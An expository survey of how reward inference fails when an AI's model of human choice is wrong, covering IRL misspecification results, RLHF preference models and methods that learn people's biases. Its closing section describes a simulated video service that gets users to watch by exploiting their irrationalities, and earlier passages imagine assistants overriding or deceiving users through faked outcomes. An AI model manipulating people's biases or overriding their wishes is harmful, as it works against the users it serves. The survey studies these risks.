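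In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan show that when a robot is wrong about which options a person has, the effect on the inferred objective is catastrophic in some cases. The harm depends on the direction of the error. If the person can see options A, B and C but the robot thinks they can see only B and C, the robot can't interpret a choice of A and learns nothing about A's value. But a Boltzmann chooser picks B and C in the same ratio whether or not A is available, so the robot still compares B and C correctly. For such a person, a robot that is unsure whether A was visible does less harm by leaving A out than by including it.

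### Mistakes about actions, information and plans

In an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, Steinhardt and Evans list several things a designer can misunderstand about a person. The robot above was wrong about the person's *actions*. If an agent wrongly thinks someone could have done something, it may conclude that they place a high value on not doing it. With recorded data, the agent may also have to work out what the actions were. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Whether the blow is evidence of the pilot's values depends on mental processes that the algorithm never observes. If the designer uses a standard action classifier, its assumptions determine whether the blow counts as evidence.

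A designer can also be wrong about what the person knows. If someone walks to a café and finds it closed, an agent that assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk. Similarly, if someone keeps resetting a forgotten password, an agent that assumes they remember it may infer that they enjoy resetting it.

*Long-term plans* cause a different difficulty. Suppose a person does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the real goal could be right every time, but small errors in its account of the plan can bring it below 99%, and a designer who selects models by accuracy will then keep the wrong one. Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable to expect the better explanation to predict better, since a person working towards a goal does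 the boring task in a recognisably purposeful way. But they point out that for years, language models that treated a sentence as a plain sequence of words predicted text better than models built on its grammatical structure. The available data add to the difficulty, because internet logs may show a student reading course notes every night but are less likely to include the exam or the internship that followed.

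Steinhardt and Evans also simulate a procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task. The task takes 1 unit of effort and brings an unknown reward R, and each day's delay carries a very small penalty. She does it on the last day. A fully rational person would do the task at once or never, so under a model of a rational person with random noise, each day of waiting is evidence that R is small. After six days, the agent using this model was very confident that Alice didn't care about the task. When she did it, the estimate of R returned to roughly its starting point, because under this model only a very noisy person would wait and then do the task. An assistant that acted on the day-six estimate might have cancelled something she wanted to do.

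A second agent allowed that Alice might give too much weight to immediate costs, and it never became confident that she didn't care. It inferred her bias along with her objective, which raises other difficulties.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

These examples show that a wrong model can mislead an agent but not which wrong models do. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise answer for an agent with unlimited data. Let f be the agent's human model, which maps each reward function to a policy, and let g be the person's real planner. The person has the reward function R\* and the agent observes the policy g(R\*). It then settles on some reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R\*). The model f is robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

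1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce.
4. f and g are different.

Condition 1, the main one, requires any reward function the agent infers from this person to be equivalent to the true one. Condition 2 requires the same when the agent's model is correct, and condition 3 ensures that the agent never observes behaviour its model rules out. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. Under the weaker one, two reward functions are equivalent if they have the same best policies. Under the stronger one, they must rank all policies in the same order, which matters when the agent can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among worse ones.

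| Human model | Errors tolerated if only the best policies must match | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking must match |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes a best action | None | None, and the ranking is uncertain even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on unpredictability |

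The results follow from a lemma. A model that meets condition 2 tolerates a person exactly when that person behaves as the model would predict for someone with a different but equivalent objective. For example, a Boltzmann chooser with β = 2 behaves like one with β = 1 whose rewards are all twice as large, and doubling every reward gives an equivalent objective. Confusing these two choosers mattered for the tea drinker's trip to the shop only because the agent had not inferred the trip's cost from the same choices.

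As the middle column shows, the Boltzmann model tolerates any pattern of mistakes as long as the best action is the person's most frequent one in every situation. Systematic biases violate that condition. For example, Alice's most frequent action was to wait, and the tea drinker with a negative β usually took the drink they liked less.

The model that assumes the person always chooses the best action cannot treat even an occasional inferior action as a mistake.

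### Discount rates and beliefs about how the world works

To invert a human model, the agent also needs the person's discount rate, γ, and the probability that each action leads to each outcome. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models is robust to an error in either, even if the inferred objective only has to have the same best policies as the true one. They found the result for γ surprising, since researchers usually pick its value somewhat arbitrarily. They supposed in the 2022 paper that a nearly correct γ would still lead to nearly correct policies, but left the question open.

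In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that there is no such guarantee. They compare reward functions using a measure called STARC, which removes differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, rescales both functions to the same size and takes half the distance between them. Rescaling is needed because R and 100R are far apart by ordinary distance but express the same objective, while 0.001R and −0.001R are close together but express opposite ones. The STARC distance is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for opposite rankings. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so an estimate at that distance from the truth is about as good as a random guess.

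They prove that if the assumed γ differs at all from the person's, the standard models can't guarantee an error below 0.5. The shaping terms from the park example, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), explain why. They cancel along a path only if the γ in them equals the γ used to discount. Suppose the agent assumes 0.90 and the walker's discount is really 0.89. With Φ = 1,000 in the park and 0 elsewhere, a term of

(0.90 − 0.89) × 1,000 = 10

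is left over for every step that ends in the park. The agent regards the reward functions with and without shaping as interchangeable. By the walker's own discounting, one of them pays her ten extra points a step for being in the park, and with Φ = −1,000 it would charge her ten. A smaller error in γ leaves just as much over if Φ is larger.

The same thing happens with probabilities. A bet that gives 1,001 points for heads and −999 for tails is worth 1 point on average if the coin is fair, so an agent that assumes a fair coin can't distinguish this reward function from one that gives 1 point either way. If heads comes up 51% of the time, the bet is worth 21 points on average.

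These worst cases involve strange reward functions, with thousand-point terms that almost cancel. An agent whose prior favours modest rewards would seldom believe in such terms. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate reward functions might avoid the problem, provided the true one stays in the set. In the extreme case where the designer knows that only one transition carries any reward, γ no longer affects which policy is best. The theorems therefore don't establish how large the error typically is.

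They also show that if a human model is continuous, as the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models are, two nearly identical policies can correspond to nearly opposite objectives. A person with β = 1 who values tea 0.001 more than coffee drinks tea on 50.025% of mornings. If they value coffee 0.001 more, they drink tea on 49.975%. Under STARC, confusing the two is the largest possible error, because STARC ignores the size of the rewards. Serving the wrong drink barely matters to someone who is almost indifferent, but it matters a lot to someone who cares strongly and chooses almost at random, and the person's choices don't show which is the case.

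### People whose plans change as time passes

A single discount rate is itself a doubtful assumption. With a constant γ, a person's preferences between future events stay the same as the events approach. Many behavioural studies suggest that people discount *hyperbolically*, giving a reward that is t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), so that their preferences can reverse. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym membership. Buying it is worth −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, while going home is worth 0. With k = 1, the full plan looks worthwhile at the start:

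−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Once the person has bought the membership, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

What they do depends on how they handle the reversal. A *resolute* person keeps to the original plan, buys the membership and exercises. A *naïve* person doesn't foresee the reversal, so they buy the membership and then go home. A *sophisticated* person foresees it and never buys the membership. An agent that assumes a constant γ can explain the naïve person's behavior only by supposing that they value buying memberships or going home afterwards.

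Knowing how the person discounts doesn't fully solve the problem. Skalse and Abate add Boltzmann noise to all three types and show that even unlimited data leave several candidate reward functions, some of which have different best policies under a constant discount factor γ. This is true of nearly every task with a fixed maximum length, unless the person's discount over the first step equals γ. An agent meant to plan more consistently than the person does may therefore be unable to learn which consistent plan would serve them. It is an open question what happens if the agent assumes the wrong discount function.

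### When small errors in the model stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they also start with a worst case. They measure the error in the human model by its KL divergence from the person's real policy, which is zero when the two assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge.

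In an example from Hong and colleagues, an action is a number a between 0 and 1 and the reward is a^θ × (1 − a)^(1−θ), so a person most prefers the action equal to their θ. The agent observes the single action a = 1, assumes a Boltzmann chooser and infers that θ is near 1. But the person's θ is actually near 0, and they give a tiny interval around a = 1 a billion times the weight that a Boltzmann chooser would. The interval can be so narrow that the divergence between the assumed model and the person's behavior falls below any threshold, yet the estimate of θ is wrong by almost its entire range. Hong and colleagues prove that for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any data set, some person who deviates just as slightly from the model would mislead the agent on a similar scale.

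They don't expect to meet such a person. The peculiarity would have to apply to exactly the actions the agent happened to observe, and someone with this habit would hardly ever act within such a narrow interval.

Their positive result assumes that the policies are *strongly log-concave*. This means that if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve bends downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Let D be the average divergence between the person's choices and the model's predictions at the true objective, θ\*. The expected squared error of the estimate is then at most 2D/c. With plenty of data, the argument is short:

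1. The agent picks the θ that predicts the person's choices best. Predictions at θ\* fall short of perfect by D, so the agent's choice can improve on θ\* by at most D.
2. Because of the curvature, a θ at distance x from the best-fitting one predicts worse by at least (c/2)x².
3. So θ\* can be no further from the agent's estimate than the x for which (c/2)x² = D.

The assumption is roughly that once an action has become less attractive as θ rises, it doesn't become attractive again. This natural-sounding assumption can fail in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which moving up is the best action when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

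The bound also depends on D, which the agent can't compute without knowing the true objective. In the example with options A, B and C, if A is the best, the robot's model predicts that the person will take A 89% of the time. D is then about 2.2, which is a large error. But the model fits the data perfectly under the objective the robot settles on, so the error appears to be zero. A good fit to the data is therefore not evidence that D is small.

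For particular biases, Hong and colleagues bound D by the size of the bias. If the person's discount is γ\* and the agent assumes γ, D is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ\*))

With five actions, rewards up to 3 and discounts of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to 500, which is far too loose to be useful. Under the formula, the limit on D shrinks in proportion to the bias, but the experiments are better evidence of how large the errors are.

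Hong and colleagues ran some of these experiments on small grids, where an agent had to infer the reward for reaching a goal. The goal was worth 3, a nearer stopping point was worth 1, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The simulated people either underestimated this risk or cared too little about the future. Hong and colleagues also used Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. There, the agent had to infer the position of the landing pad from the actions of simulated players who misjudged the engines or were still learning. In each setting, small errors in the model of the person produced small errors in the agent's estimate.

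Finally, they collected games from ten people and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the agent's model of the player step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation, the estimate of the landing pad's position improved. A better model therefore helped in this game, but the "true" human policy was a program's average of the ten players, and the improved models were blends that included the same program.

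Skalse and Abate criticise the theorem because it measures error by ordinary distance, assumes that a single reward function fits the data best and leaves strong log-concavity mostly unexamined. The assumption of a single best fit explains much of the disagreement. In every experiment by Hong and colleagues, the agent already knew the form of the objective and had to find only one number, so the inferred objective could not include shaping terms. When a designer knows that much, improving the human model is likely to make the inferred objective steadily more accurate, but this isn't assured when the agent has to consider every possible reward function.

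### What people judge when they compare two clips

Human models also fail in RLHF, where the signals are comparisons. When the behaviour lasts for several steps, people usually see two short clips and say which they prefer. The standard model assumes that they go by *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within each clip, with Boltzmann noise. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people go by *regret* instead, meaning how much value the actions in the clip threw away. When actions have certain outcomes, the formula is

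regret of a clip = V\*(first state) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V\*(last state))

where V\* is the value a person could still obtain from a state by acting as well as possible.

Suppose a walker loses 1 point for each step until she reaches her goal, and two clips start with her five steps away. In the first she takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second she takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. The regret of the first is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and that of the second is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people will prefer the first clip about 98% of the time.

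Knox and colleagues also describe a clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet. In a game such as chess, where the reward comes only at the end, the standard model treats people as indifferent between any two clips that stop before the game is over.

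The standard model can fail even if people do choose by partial return. Adding 2 points to every step leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged, so the agent can't tell whether each step adds or subtracts 1 point. If it concludes that steps add points, it will never finish the task. Knox and colleagues prove that the partial-return model may fail to identify a reward function with the right best policies when tasks vary in length, when answers contain no noise, or when clips last a single step. Unlimited comparisons based on regret do identify such a reward function.

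Knox and colleagues then collected comparisons from people in a grid world where the outcome of every action was certain. The regret model predicted people's answers better than the partial return model did, and the reward functions learned with it led to policies that served the objective better. This is good evidence against partial return as a general assumption, but the regret model is also fixed and can be wrong too. It assumes people can recognise the best course of action when they see it, which a novice watching chess can't do. It also assumes they judge decisions rather than luck, so that they would mark down the purchase of a lottery ticket that happened to win. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is put.

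### Training people to answer as the model assumes

If the way people judge can shift, designers could keep the model fixed and change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests whether training and interface design can make people's comparisons conform to a chosen preference model. In one experiment, the researchers gave participants the information they would need to apply the model, but this was only a proof of concept because the researchers had to know the reward function already. In another, they trained participants to follow a particular model.

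The easiest method was to change the question that participants answered. This moved answers towards the preference model the researchers were targeting, but the effect was statistically significant only for some models in some settings. The paper also notes that most RLHF for language models treats each answer as a single step, which largely removes the difference between preference models. Getting people to answer according to a chosen model would therefore matter most for robots and other systems that act over many steps.

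The method aims to change how people report what they want without changing what they want, so it needs a task in which the two can be separated. It also works only for signals that people give on request. A film service can reword a survey, but it can't train its users to choose films in the way its model assumes.

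## Learning a person's biases together with their objective

An agent with a wrong fixed model of the person can become more and more certain of the wrong objective. It can instead treat the model as unknown and estimate it from the same signals, as Steinhardt and Evans did when they let an agent infer a procrastinator's bias along with her goal. But for every objective, some planner would produce the observed behaviour, so behaviour alone can't determine both the planner and the objective. Any method for learning both has to assume that some pairs of planner and objective are more likely than others, and the methods differ mainly in this assumption.

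### A short menu of biases

The agent can be given a list of possible biases. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a person by what they value, what they believe about the world, how noisily they choose, how steeply they discount the future, and whether they foresee their own changes of mind. Their algorithm gives every combination a prior probability and updates them all with Bayes' rule. The list itself settles the choice between planners that would otherwise fit the person's behaviour equally well, because it leaves some of them out. Its noise setting runs from random choice to perfect choice, which excludes anyone who reliably picks what they like less, and every systematic error has to be a false belief or a form of hyperbolic discounting.

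In one of their scenarios, a diner taking the shortest path to a vegetarian café passes a donut store and goes in, although an identical store was closer to where she started. If she wanted donuts all along, she should have gone to the nearer store, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. A naïve hyperbolic discounter, who doesn't foresee her own change of mind, would do what she did.

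To see what this implies about her objective, suppose a donut is worth 6 on arrival and −4 one step later, while the café is worth nothing on arrival and C one step later. She divides anything d steps away by 1 + d. At the start, the nearer donut store is two steps away and the café is five:

donuts: 6/3 − 4/4 = 1, café: C/7

At the door of the second donut store, the café is two steps further on:

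donuts: 6 − 4/2 = 4, café: C/4

She sets out for the café only if C is above 7, and gives in to the donuts only if C is below 16. So even though she ate donuts, the agent can conclude that she values the café more than the donuts, which are worth 2 in total. Evans and colleagues' algorithm likewise infers that a naïve diner values the café more, but not too much more.

A diner who foresees the temptation might take a longer route to the café to avoid the second store. If that route passes a closed noodle shop, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The algorithm assigns a probability to each explanation.

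Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with those of human judges. When 120 people knew that the diner was familiar with the area and had chosen the café before, they rated temptation as the best explanation. Other participants, who were not given this background, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and a simple preference for the second store more often than temptation. The algorithm's three most probable explanations matched theirs. Temptation scores lower here because it fits only a narrow range of values, such as C between 7 and 16.

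In a final experiment, the diner chose donuts twice and the café once, by the long route. A model that doesn't allow for changes of mind infers that she prefers donuts. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that she prefers the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points. The judges may have been evenly split, but they clearly weren't just counting her choices.

Agreement with human judges suggests that the algorithm relies on some of the assumptions people use to interpret each other. It can't show that the inference is correct, because the diner was a figure on a grid with no preferences of her own. Evans and colleagues call for a standard other than human judgement.

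### Learning the whole planner

Choosing from a fixed list of biases fails when the person's actual bias isn't on it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An agent that accounts for hyperbolic discounting but not for people's tendency to underestimate how long tasks take might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and might even delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

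Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. It is modeled on value iteration, a standard algorithm that computes the value of each square on a map by repeatedly adding the square's reward to the value of the best square within reach. The network repeats this step ten times with adjustable weights, so training can make it plan as a biased person would, for example by overestimating the chance that a move succeeds.

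The network is *differentiable*, meaning one can calculate how a small change to any weight or reward would change the policy. Training can therefore make the network reproduce the person's moves by adjusting the weights when the rewards are known, or the rewards when the weights are fixed.

The method assumes that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This still allows a planner that minimises reward, so Shah and colleagues tried two further assumptions:

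- **Some rewards are known.** The network learns the person's planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then uses it to infer the rewards in another 1,000.
- **The person is close to optimal.** The network first learns to imitate simulated optimal agents. Training on the person's behaviour then adjusts the planner and the rewards together, and the near-optimal start makes it unlikely to end up at a planner that seeks the worst outcome.

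Experimenters can sometimes arrange to know a person's rewards exactly. In a 2020 interview with Shah, the podcast host Daniel Filan pointed out that economists can pay participants in lottery tickets. For someone who maximises expected value, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one, however much they value the prize.

The tests used simulated people on 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. The people planned in one of six ways, with or without Boltzmann noise, making twelve kinds in all. Some planned optimally, some were naïve or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some overestimated or underestimated the chance that their moves would succeed. The score is the percentage of the available reward that an agent would collect by planning perfectly for the objective it had inferred.

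| Method | Average over all twelve | Optimal person | Boltzmann noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Network trained to imitate a Boltzmann chooser | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Network trained to imitate an optimal planner | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Exact planning, person assumed optimal | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |
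| Learned planner, neither extra assumption | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The version without either extra assumption learned an almost useless objective, but it was the best at predicting what an optimal person would do on new grids, with 72% accuracy against 64% for the version with a near-optimal start. This small experiment supports Christiano's warning that accurate prediction doesn't separate what a person wants from the mistakes they make.

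Learning the planner did better on average than assuming one, as long as all the methods used a network. But the network plans only approximately, which lowered performance by about ten points when the person was optimal. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the gain from learning biases.

The full results suggest that the gain was also small because these biases did little to hide the objective. When people were biased but not noisy, exact planning on the false assumption that they were optimal scored between 87.5 and 98.9, better than either learned planner. Shah told Filan that the score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward, and a biased person who eventually reaches that square still reveals which one it is. Biases that keep people from what they want most would be a harder test, and learning them might matter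 more.

Shah had also expected known rewards to help much more than they did. They helped a lot with noisy hyperbolic discounters (98.5 against 75.8 for the naïve type) but made little difference on average. Shah and colleagues think the average difference was small because the version with known rewards didn't start from an optimal planner, although most of the simulated people were close to optimal.

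By the time of the interview, Shah viewed the Boltzmann model more favorably. He told Filan that a useful model must give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one, which the Boltzmann model does. He still expected it to interpret a person's systematic mistakes as things the person wants.

### A habit as one mistake instead of many

The Boltzmann model leads an agent to misread systematic mistakes because it treats each choice as independent of the others. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, imagine a commuter who has taken route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. An agent that uses the Boltzmann model and knows the commuter just wants a short walk learns nothing from those four days and still predicts route B for the fifth with high confidence.

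Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead:

P(π) is proportional to exp(β × J(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward from following π. The person in effect draws one policy and keeps to it, so their past choices are evidence about their future ones. Suppose the commuter has a habit of taking either A or B on nine days in ten, and the prior favours the B habit by ten to one. Four days of A multiply the odds of the A habit by 9⁴, or 6,561. The agent then favours the A habit by about 656 to 1 and predicts A for the fifth day with a probability of about 90%.

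Real tasks have too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network to generate good and varied ones. They tested this method on Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook soup together. The method predicted real people's moves far more accurately than the Boltzmann model did, and about as well as an imitation model trained on much more human data. It also improved an agent's play with a simulated partner.

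In these tests the agent already knew the reward function. Laidlaw and Dragan only hope the same model will help agents infer an unknown one, but a small calculation suggests how it could. Suppose the agent starts with even odds on whether the commuter values A or B more, by 1 point in either case. Under the ordinary Boltzmann model with β = 1, the odds that the commuter prefers A are multiplied by about 2.7 each day they choose it, reaching 55 to 1 after four days and more than ten trillion to one after thirty. If the agent instead thinks people are ten times as likely to have the habit that suits them as the one that doesn't, the odds never exceed ten to one, because thirty days of the same habit could all come from one mistake.

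The limit also applies if the commuter really does prefer A. The agent would need a different kind of evidence, such as what the commuter says when someone points out the shorter route. Under the model, better policies are still more probable, which lets the agent distinguish an objective from its opposite. Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge that the model may perform poorly for people who are far from optimal.

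### How much to trust each signal

A more modest approach keeps the usual Boltzmann formula and learns only β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) first gives people calibration tasks with a stated reward function. The method sets β to the value that makes their answers most probable, then uses it to infer unknown objectives. It fits a separate β to each type of feedback, since people may find it much easier to compare two routes than to demonstrate a good one. With simulated Boltzmann choosers, 20 calibration answers were enough for the fitted β to work almost as well as the true one. When the feedback was very noisy, the fitted β did much better than the common default of β = 1.

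They also found that overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. Suppose a person picks an option that is worth 2 less than the best one. Under the true objective, the probability of this choice is at most exp(−2β), which is 14% if the agent assumes β = 1 but only 0.005% if it assumes β = 5. An agent that assumes β = 5 would therefore almost rule out the true objective after a single such mistake. If the person always picks the best option, the true objective remains among those that fit best whatever β the agent assumes, so underestimating β mainly makes the agent less confident than it could be.

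An agent that chooses what to ask also needs a good estimate of β. Ghosal and colleagues found that an agent learns more from demonstrations than from comparisons when people are reliable, but more from comparisons when people are very unreliable. An agent that always starts with demonstrations and then refines with comparisons can therefore waste questions.

Fitting β also improved inference when people had systematic biases, both in simulations and in a user study. But a lower β only makes the agent learn less from each mistake, and gives it no information about the direction of the mistake. Calibration may also miss the biases that matter. Someone who gives in to a drink they would rather have skipped may have no trouble following a researcher's points scheme, because the points don't tempt them.

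A person's reliability can also vary with the situation, so *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant β with a function of the person's state. This is more realistic, but if β can take any value in each state, an agent can't tell a person who is careless in some situation from one who doesn't care what happens there, because choices depend only on β multiplied by the difference in value.

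Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each judgement that goes into a reward model. Earlier work had varied it by annotator or by question difficulty. They use the example of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most people say it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

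A language model estimates the probability D that the answer a person preferred reflects such a bias. The method then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

where t is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls once D passes it. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, a judgement with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. D depends on the answer, not just the question, so someone who avoids the trap in the Linda problem keeps their full influence.

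Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger cognitive biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A fixed β can't overcome such a majority, because it scales good and bad labels equally. With β between 0.1 and 1, the trained language models answered correctly about 1.7% of the time on the larger of two data sets. The new method raised this to 67.6%, compared with 42.4% for the same model before any of this training.

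The language model that judges the labels supplies the assumption about what counts as a mistake. For the 21 types of bias that it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the method improved the results by over 80 percentage points. For four types where its accuracy was near chance, the method barely improved them. The researchers also used 20 annotated examples of each bias to reverse the judge's verdicts where it was consistently wrong. The experiment shows that a good detector of mistakes can compensate for bad labels when training a reward model. However, the labels didn't come from people, and the questions had agreed correct answers. Horter and colleagues recognise a risk of paternalism when a language model overrides what people say they prefer, and this risk is greater for questions of taste or value.

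### How a known bias can help

These methods treat a bias as hiding the objective. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that a bias can also reveal it if the agent knows what the bias is. In one of the paper's examples, a person can move towards either of two rewards, worth 1 and 4, but risks falling into a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimistic person heads for the larger reward despite the risk.

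We can add some numbers to see why. Suppose that going for either reward carries a 50% chance of falling into the hole, which costs 10, and that staying away is worth 0. Even the larger reward isn't worth the risk:

0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3

An optimist who puts the chance of falling at 10% expects 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 from going for the larger reward and −0.1 from going for the smaller. They go for the larger one, and an agent that knows about their optimism learns from this choice which reward is larger.

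If the agent wrongly assumes that the person knows the odds, it will conclude that the reward exceeds 10, since otherwise the trip would not be worth the risk. It might then carry the person past the hole, at an average loss of 3. The person's bias helps the agent only if the agent models it correctly.

In general, a planner is informative if it turns different objectives into different behaviour, and a perfectly rational planner sometimes turns many objectives into the same behaviour. This doesn't make it good for people to be biased, since the optimist reveals more by risking the hole. It also doesn't help an agent find out which bias a person has.

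### What watching leaves open and what a test can settle

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask in *From Observation to Intervention* whether an agent can discover that a person is biased at all. Their simulated user repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the results, while the agent sees only the choices. On each round, the user draws a plausible success rate for each option from their current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. A biased user misperceives the results but learns correctly from what they perceive.

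One type of bias is static. The user registers a real success as a success with probability u and a real failure as a success with probability v. If an option succeeds at a rate μ, the user perceives a success rate of

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose a viewer enjoys 40% of thrillers but remembers half of the disappointing ones as good. They perceive a success rate of 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, the same rate that an unbiased viewer who enjoys 70% of thrillers would perceive. Biechy and colleagues prove that the two kinds of viewer make the same choices with the same probabilities, however long the agent watches. In their simulations, classifiers trained on thousands of histories did no better than chance at telling them apart.

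How much this matters depends on u and v. The formula is equivalent to ν = v + (u − v)μ, so if u is greater than v, the viewer still ranks genres in the right order. A film service can then recommend the right genre without detecting the bias, although it may overestimate how much the viewer would gain from a film compared with an evening walk. If u is less than v, the order reverses and the viewer pursues what they enjoy least. Their choices look the same as those of an unbiased viewer with the opposite tastes, just as (p, R) and (−p, −R) predict the same behaviour.

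The other type is confirmation bias, in which the user discounts failures that contradict a high expectation. Such a user can settle on a poor option and never leave it. In one simulation with four options, biased users lost 17 times as much as unbiased users over 1,000 rounds. It is an open question whether an agent can detect this bias just by watching the user.

An agent that can intervene can detect confirmation bias by making an option the user already trusts fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a user with confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to tell the two types apart well. When the agent had to wait for the user to pick the option instead of forcing the choice, it took 27 rounds.

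The same test can fail for static bias. If v = 0, the biased user registers every forced failure as a failure, as an unbiased user does, so the two still behave identically. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would work when v is above 0.

The test also compares only one specified kind of biased user with one specified kind of unbiased user. A real person might keep returning to a failing option out of habit, or because they have good reason to expect it to recover. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice and that fabricating outcomes should be prohibited. They recommend low-stakes tests that have the person's consent and use counter-evidence the person can check.

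### Language models as a source of assumptions about people

All of these methods need prior knowledge about how people choose and what counts as a mistake. Language models might supply it, because they learn from large amounts of text in which people explain, excuse and criticise one another's choices.

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu et al., 2024) compared the predictions of several leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with a large set of human decisions. The models' predictions were closer to what a person maximising expected value would do than to what people did. However, when the models had to use someone's choices to infer what that person wanted, their inferences closely matched those of human judges, who also tend to assume that other people are rational.

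This match is useful if the agent needs the assumptions that people use to interpret each other. But if those assumptions make people look more rational than they are, the agent will make the same error and treat some of their mistakes as things they wanted.

The models in that study are now two years old. In the work by Horter and colleagues, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking picked out the more biased of two answers 98% of the time on a set of 205 questions. A much smaller model, Mistral-7B, scored 82% on a larger set after calibration and did significantly better than chance on 24 of 29 types of bias. These results are encouraging, but the questions cover well-known biases that are probably described in the models' training data. They don't test whether a model can spot an unfamiliar person's mistake in an everyday choice, where nobody has written down the right answer.

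Biechy and colleagues also had a language model look for biased users while intervening in their choices. At its best, it gave a biased user a higher score than an unbiased one 92% of the time, but it was less accurate when it had to decide whether a particular user was biased. An assistant that corrects for a person's biases has to make that kind of decision, and if it wrongly decided that the person was biased, it would override something they really want.

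### Knowing the biases but not the wants

An agent may learn a person's biases before it learns their objective, as Shah and colleagues' method does when it fits the planner first. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) argues that knowing only the biases is the most dangerous kind of partial knowledge for a system that doesn't yet share the person's goals. Such a system can achieve its own goals by exploiting people's irrationalities, whereas one that knew only what people want would have to offer them something of value.

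They illustrate this with a simulated service that picks one of 1,000 videos each day and tries to get a user to watch it to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to the user's preferences and five, such as cliffhangers, that exploit their irrationalities. The probability that the user finishes the video is

exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

Δ_R measures how far the video is from the user's preferences, and Δ_p measures how far it is from the tricks that work best on the user. The user benefits only from a good match with their preferences. Watching is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to them, and doing something else is worth 0.

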